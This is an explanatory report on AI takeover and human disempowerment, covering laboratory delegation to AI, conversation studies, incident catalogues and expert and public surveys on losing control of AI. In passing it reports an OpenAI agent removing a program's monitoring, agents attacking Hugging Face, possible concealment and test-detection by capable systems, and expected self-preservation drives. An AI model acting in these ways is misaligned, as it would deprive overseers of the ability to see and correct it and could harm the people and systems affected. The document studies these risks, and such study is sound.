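In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes kinds of disempowerment that discussions of AI often conflate. He focuses on AI systems that actively seize power and sets aside gradual disempowerment, but his distinctions apply to both.

He defines domination as illegitimate power over another person. Some power over people is legitimate. A basketball coach, for example, can tell players how to train, with their consent and for their benefit, without disempowering them. Incapacitation means losing the ability to build a good life, for instance by getting food and shelter, forming friendships or doing something meaningful. Humanity is disenfranchised when people no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation.

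Someone can suffer one of these without the others. If AI systems ran the economy well and shared the proceeds, people might live comfortably while deciding nothing important, as in the case of kind rule. They would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Whether they were also dominated would depend partly on whether the machines had to consider their interests. Kulveit and his co-authors mainly describe disenfranchisement, though they think it could lead to the loss of everything else.

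Bales concludes that the most radical disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. But partial disempowerment would also matter, and people could lose influence over one area of life, such as lending or hiring, long before they lost it over civilisation.

### How much work laboratories give to AI

If people are handing over decisions to AI, the change should show first at AI companies, which have the newest systems and the staff most willing to use them. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company accepted into its shared codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

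This figure measures who produced the code, not who decided what it should do. Programs called compilers have long written nearly all the instructions that computers execute, and programmers have stayed in control because a compiler reliably does what their code tells it to do. An AI model has far more latitude, but an engineer who specifies a change, reads the result and rejects bad versions could still control code that she did not type.

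In a measure more relevant to human control, Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" here means that Claude carries out the work under human supervision, at a level the company calls AL4. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so Claude helped measure its own share of the work. The company also sells Claude, and a high figure helps promote it.

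OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reports that a person had to step in on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI also measured its own success, and its definition differs too much from Anthropic's to compare the two companies.

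These figures show where a requirement for control could fail, though none shows that one has. As agents produce more, people have less time to check each piece of work, and fewer people practise doing the work themselves. The OpenAI agent that removed a program's monitoring was doing the kind of routine coding that companies now delegate. If reviewers accept such changes without reading them, agents could weaken the sensing part of the loop by accident.

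More useful figures would include how much AI-written code people read before accepting it, how often they reject it, and how long they would need to repair a serious fault without AI. A laboratory could test this last ability by having one team work without AI for a week every few months. If the work only slowed down, people would have kept the ability to take over. If nobody could explain how the team's systems worked, the laboratory would have passively lost some control, however good its products were.

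### What people hand over in conversation

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides the best direct evidence on users. Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud studied about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to classify the conversations, which protected users' privacy but meant people checked only a small part of the work.

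The researchers looked for conversations that might lead someone to believe something false, make a value judgement that was not really their own, or act against their own values. For example, an assistant might confirm a user's false belief that people are conspiring against him, tell a user whether her partner is a bad person without asking what matters to her, or write a personal message that a user sends word for word and later regrets.

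| Severe potential for | Rate | Approximate number in 1.5 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1,150 |
| Value judgements that are not the user's own | 1 in 2,100 | 710 |
| Actions against the user's own values | 1 in 6,000 | 250 |

Milder forms were much more common, at about 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Severe cases are rare, but if an assistant had 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,300 would mean about 77,000 a day with severe potential for false beliefs.

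Each type threatens a different part of control. A person with false beliefs can't sense what is happening, and someone who borrows her values from an assistant has partly given up setting her own goals. Someone whose actions don't fit her values has goals but isn't pursuing them. Users tended to rate the potentially disempowering conversations more highly than others. Similarly, people in the writing-assistant experiments felt in control while the assistant influenced their opinions. A company that trained its models mainly to please users might therefore unintentionally make the problem worse.

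The rates also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not say why. Claude's behaviour might have changed, or people might have become more willing to bring Claude personal problems.

These results show only potential effects, because the researchers could see what a user and Claude wrote but usually not what the user believed or did afterwards. They also had no comparison with what the user would have done after talking to a friend, who can also confirm a conspiracy theory or write a regrettable message. The study covers only Anthropic's chatbot, and Anthropic took part in it. It may also miss slower changes, such as a loss of skill over several years, because no single conversation would show them. Douglas and Duvenaud also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the two works are not independent, though this doesn't make the data wrong.

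The study only weakly supports Kulveit and his co-authors' larger argument, because it shows that some individuals let an assistant judge for them but not that states or markets have begun to need people less.

### Applying this record to more capable systems

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue drawn largely from companies' own publications, warns that much more severe incidents may have gone unreported or undetected. This problem grows as systems become more capable than the people overseeing them, because attempts at concealment that often fail for a weak system might succeed for a much stronger one. A fall in reported incidents could then mean either that systems had become safer or that they had become better at hiding what they do.

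Investigators could reduce this uncertainty for existing models. According to The Decoder, METR said after the July attack that an investigation should establish whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training had caused its behaviour. Researchers can rerun a model thousands of times to find out. They can't do this with a system that nobody has built, and results from its predecessors might not carry over, especially if it can tell when it is being tested.

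One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the July attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one. This is a personal judgement, and the smaller incidents of September to November were also warnings. But the worry is reasonable, because people can learn from a failure only if they can still change things afterwards. A history of failures they recovered from therefore can't show that they would recover from the next.

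Usage data are a limited guide to human control because they record what people hand over to AI systems while the systems work well and nobody needs to take anything back. A far more capable assistant would probably give people better reasons to rely on it, so present rates of reliance may underestimate future ones. It might also be better at helping users form their own judgements, if its developers trained it to do that.

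Russell asked in November how people could "retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves". The record of serious incidents covers less than a year, so it is weak evidence about whether they can. Even a 30% risk of permanently losing control in 2026 would have left a 70% chance of reaching the end of the year without it happening.

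## Surveys of experts and the public

Surveys can measure how far experts disagree about the danger of superintelligence and which remedies the public would accept, though they can't test whether people could control it. The longest series on the subject comes from AI Impacts, a Californian research group that has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times since 2016.

### The AI Impacts question about control

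*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. The survey asked some respondents, chosen at random, how probable it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Others saw a version with a different cause or a time limit.

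| Cause of the catastrophe | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. On the control question, the middle half of the answers spanned 29 percentage points.

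Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, since someone might also use an obedient system to design a virus. The control question should therefore have received lower answers than the general one, but it received higher ones. Each person saw only one version, so no individual was inconsistent. But chance alone would produce so large a difference in the means less than once in a hundred surveys, and the 2022 survey found a difference in the same direction (20.5% against 15.7%).

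Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. In a 1993 experiment, Eric Johnson and colleagues found that people would pay more for flight insurance covering death from terrorism than for insurance covering death from any cause.

The question also asks how likely people are to lose control and suffer a catastrophe as a result, not how likely they are to lose control at all. Someone who expected machines to take over and treat people kindly might answer 0% or 100%, depending on whether she counted kind rule as severe disempowerment.

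AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the survey again used three versions of the question. The median answer to the general version doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People like round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their minds. Across all three versions, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, compared with between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the version. Concern seems to have grown, but not doubled. The researchers answered a year and a half before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the survey doesn't show how they reacted to the attack.

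### What researchers expect of the machines

Some of the 2023 questions covered specific requirements for control. One was close to Aguirre's requirement that people understand the system, and only 20% of researchers thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know an AI system's true reasons for a choice. Of the most advanced systems in 2043, 82% thought it likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% thought it likely that some would often surprise people. Acting to gain power was the only one of 11 traits to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance of appearing in any of these systems.

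Grace and colleagues also gave researchers a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. More than half of the researchers called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they generally did not think it was more valuable to work on than those other problems.

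In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether a self-improving system could be a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found this very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible and 8% not at all plausible. Even a random sample of this size could be off by about nine percentage points either way.

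### Why experts disagree

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning how much they agreed with nine statements. The group scores below run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
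| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |

Field found that the answers clustered into two outlooks. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that an off switch would work and that others exaggerated the risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

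The three professional groups hardly differed over whether such drives would emerge, but they differed a great deal over whether people could switch the machine off. Much of their disagreement may therefore be about human control rather than the machine's drives. This reading is tentative because safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample.

Many respondents did not know the arguments for concern. Sixty-three percent of respondents knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the usual reason for expecting machines to seek power, and 58% knew at most the name of scalable oversight. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

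Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also fairly weak, at −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

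Part of the study tested whether reading an argument would change people's minds. Participants read one of four passages, including one in which Russell explains the alignment problem and a magazine article that left out catastrophic risk. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Reading one short passage is a weak test, but the result gives little support to the idea that sceptics are sceptical only because they haven't heard the argument.

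### Who answers

Most people who receive these surveys don't reply. AI Impacts got replies from about 15% of the researchers it contacted in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. Of the respondents who saw the control question in 2023, 51% gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance. Among all the researchers contacted that year, the share could be anywhere from about 8%, if everyone who didn't reply would have given a lower figure, to about 93%, if they would all have given at least 10%. Both extremes are implausible, but the answers alone can't rule them out.

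AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it tried to reduce this problem by paying respondents, typically $50 each. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to reply. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of superhuman machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole group. This is good evidence that the headline figure was not produced by people already worried about extinction.

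The sample still leaves out many of the people who know the newest systems best. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find people. Palisade Research, a non-profit group, has released interviews with 12 current and former employees of such companies, several of whom spoke openly about extinction. But SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits they are not representative.

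Survey results can depend heavily on who chooses to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their median answer to a slightly modified version of AI Impacts' general question was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median in 2023. The new wording and advances in AI since 2023 may explain part of the difference, but people who choose to attend an event about a danger are also likely to be unusually worried about it.

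A rival survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by University College London found much less concern. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". The survey asked an open question about people's concerns, and according to Portfolio only 3% named existential risk as their main one. The two surveys' findings are compatible, because researchers can worry about existential risk without it being their main concern. AI Impacts also points out that only 4% of the people contacted for the University College London survey replied.

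### Forecasts that nobody can score

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. Wording also affects the answers. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower figures after seeing the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so their estimates might be steadier, but nobody should put much weight on the difference between 5% and 10%.

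People can learn to forecast well if they quickly find out how accurate their predictions were. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* collected predictions of the longest software task that an AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours. METR published a new measurement before the survey closed, so forecasters could start checking their predictions almost immediately.

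Nobody can check forecasts of a permanent loss of control in this way, because it would happen at most once. Suppose one researcher gives it a 1% chance this century and another gives it 20%. If it doesn't happen, the first will have given that outcome a 99% chance and the second 80%, which is weak evidence of who forecast better. If control is lost, there may be nobody left able to compare the forecasts. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI with no known skill at forecasting, but argue that these experts' guesses are still among the better-informed available.

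### Whether the public wants superintelligence

In October 2025 the polling company YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to become too advanced for humans to control. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 63% thought this somewhat or very likely, while 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. At least one in ten respondents therefore thought that loss of control was likely but destruction was not, a view similar to Musk's by 2026.

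The same autumn, the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults for its report *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Aguirre helped found the institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. In the poll, 64% said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, while 5% favoured fast development without regulation.

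The 64% includes both people who want a delay and people who want a permanent ban. The difference might be small in practice, since Pérez-Acle's results suggest that a strict demand for proof could block even a safe system forever. The phrase "safe and controllable" also combines two conditions, and the poll doesn't show how many people would accept a kind machine ruler, which might be safe but not controllable.

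British opinion looks similar. In January 2025 YouGov polled about 2,300 British adults for ControlAI, another group that campaigns for limits on AI. It found that 60% supported a ban on developing AI more intelligent than humans. The sponsors of both polls wanted answers like these and had a say in the questions, but the Yahoo poll had no such sponsor and also found widespread alarm.

People may also accept a slowdown that rivals don't match. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a survey in which 65% of Americans said American companies should pace AI development even if China would not agree to do the same. The AI Policy Institute, which conducted the survey, favours regulation. The result is some evidence against Aguirre's fear that competition makes restraint impossible, though voters don't run the companies and may care more about other issues when they vote.

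The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 American national security professionals, including retired senior officers, with support from the Future of Life Institute. Its report, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), found that most of them put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuing global leadership in AI. Officials may see this trade-off differently from other groups because they have to think about military rivals.

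### Implants for illness and for enhancement

The public is much less keen on merging. The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, surveyed 10,260 American adults in November 2021 for *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022). It asked about brain implants that would help patients and ones that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately.

| Use of the implant | Question | Share saying yes |
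|---|---|---|
| Helping paralysed people to move | Do you favour it? | 77% |
| Treating mental decline in old age | Do you favour it? | 64% |
| Faster and more accurate thinking | Would widespread use be good for society? | 13% |
| Faster and more accurate thinking | Would you want one yourself? | 20% |

The drop from 77% to 20% is partly due to the questions, because letting a paralysed stranger have an operation is easier than agreeing to one yourself. But even fewer people thought widespread use would be good for society, though that question didn't involve having surgery themselves, and 56% thought it would be bad. In an earlier Pew survey of 4,726 American adults in 2016, 32% said they would want a chip that improved their concentration and thinking. The two surveys described the device differently, so the fall from 32% to 20% may not be a real change.

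In the 2021 survey, 59% said they would find the implants more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, and 53% said the same if no surgery were needed. Companies working on ways to avoid open surgery may therefore be addressing a real obstacle to acceptance. An off switch would be harder to provide if a person were deeply merged with a machine.

If only a fifth of people took implants, the rest would depend on the goodwill of those who had merged. But these answers might change. Pew asked about thinking faster, not about keeping up with a superintelligence, more than two years before Arbaugh received his implant. People often accept a medical technology once they have seen it work, as many did with in vitro fertilisation after the first birth in 1978. The pressure to keep up with colleagues that Schneider fears could also lead many people to get implants, but that would be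 poor evidence that they had freely chosen to merge.

### How much weight opinion can bear

Agreement among researchers about whether humans can govern a superintelligence would be weaker evidence than agreement among doctors that a drug works, because doctors have seen patients take the drug and no researcher has seen anyone govern a superintelligence. Even a unanimous survey would mainly show how experts judge the arguments and the experience with weaker systems, both of which other people can examine for themselves.

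Surveys can still correct false claims about what experts think, such as that no serious researcher worries about losing control of AI, or that the field expects this to cause a catastrophe. About half of those who answered the AI Impacts survey gave such a catastrophe at least a 10% chance, but the median researcher thought it unlikely.

Surveys are more direct evidence about what people would accept. A law against building superintelligence needs voters' support, and merging as a safeguard for everyone needs people willing to have implants. The American polls found majority support for such a law but not for getting implants. However, public support would not make a ban enforceable, and widespread use of implants would not ensure that the human part of a merged mind was in control.
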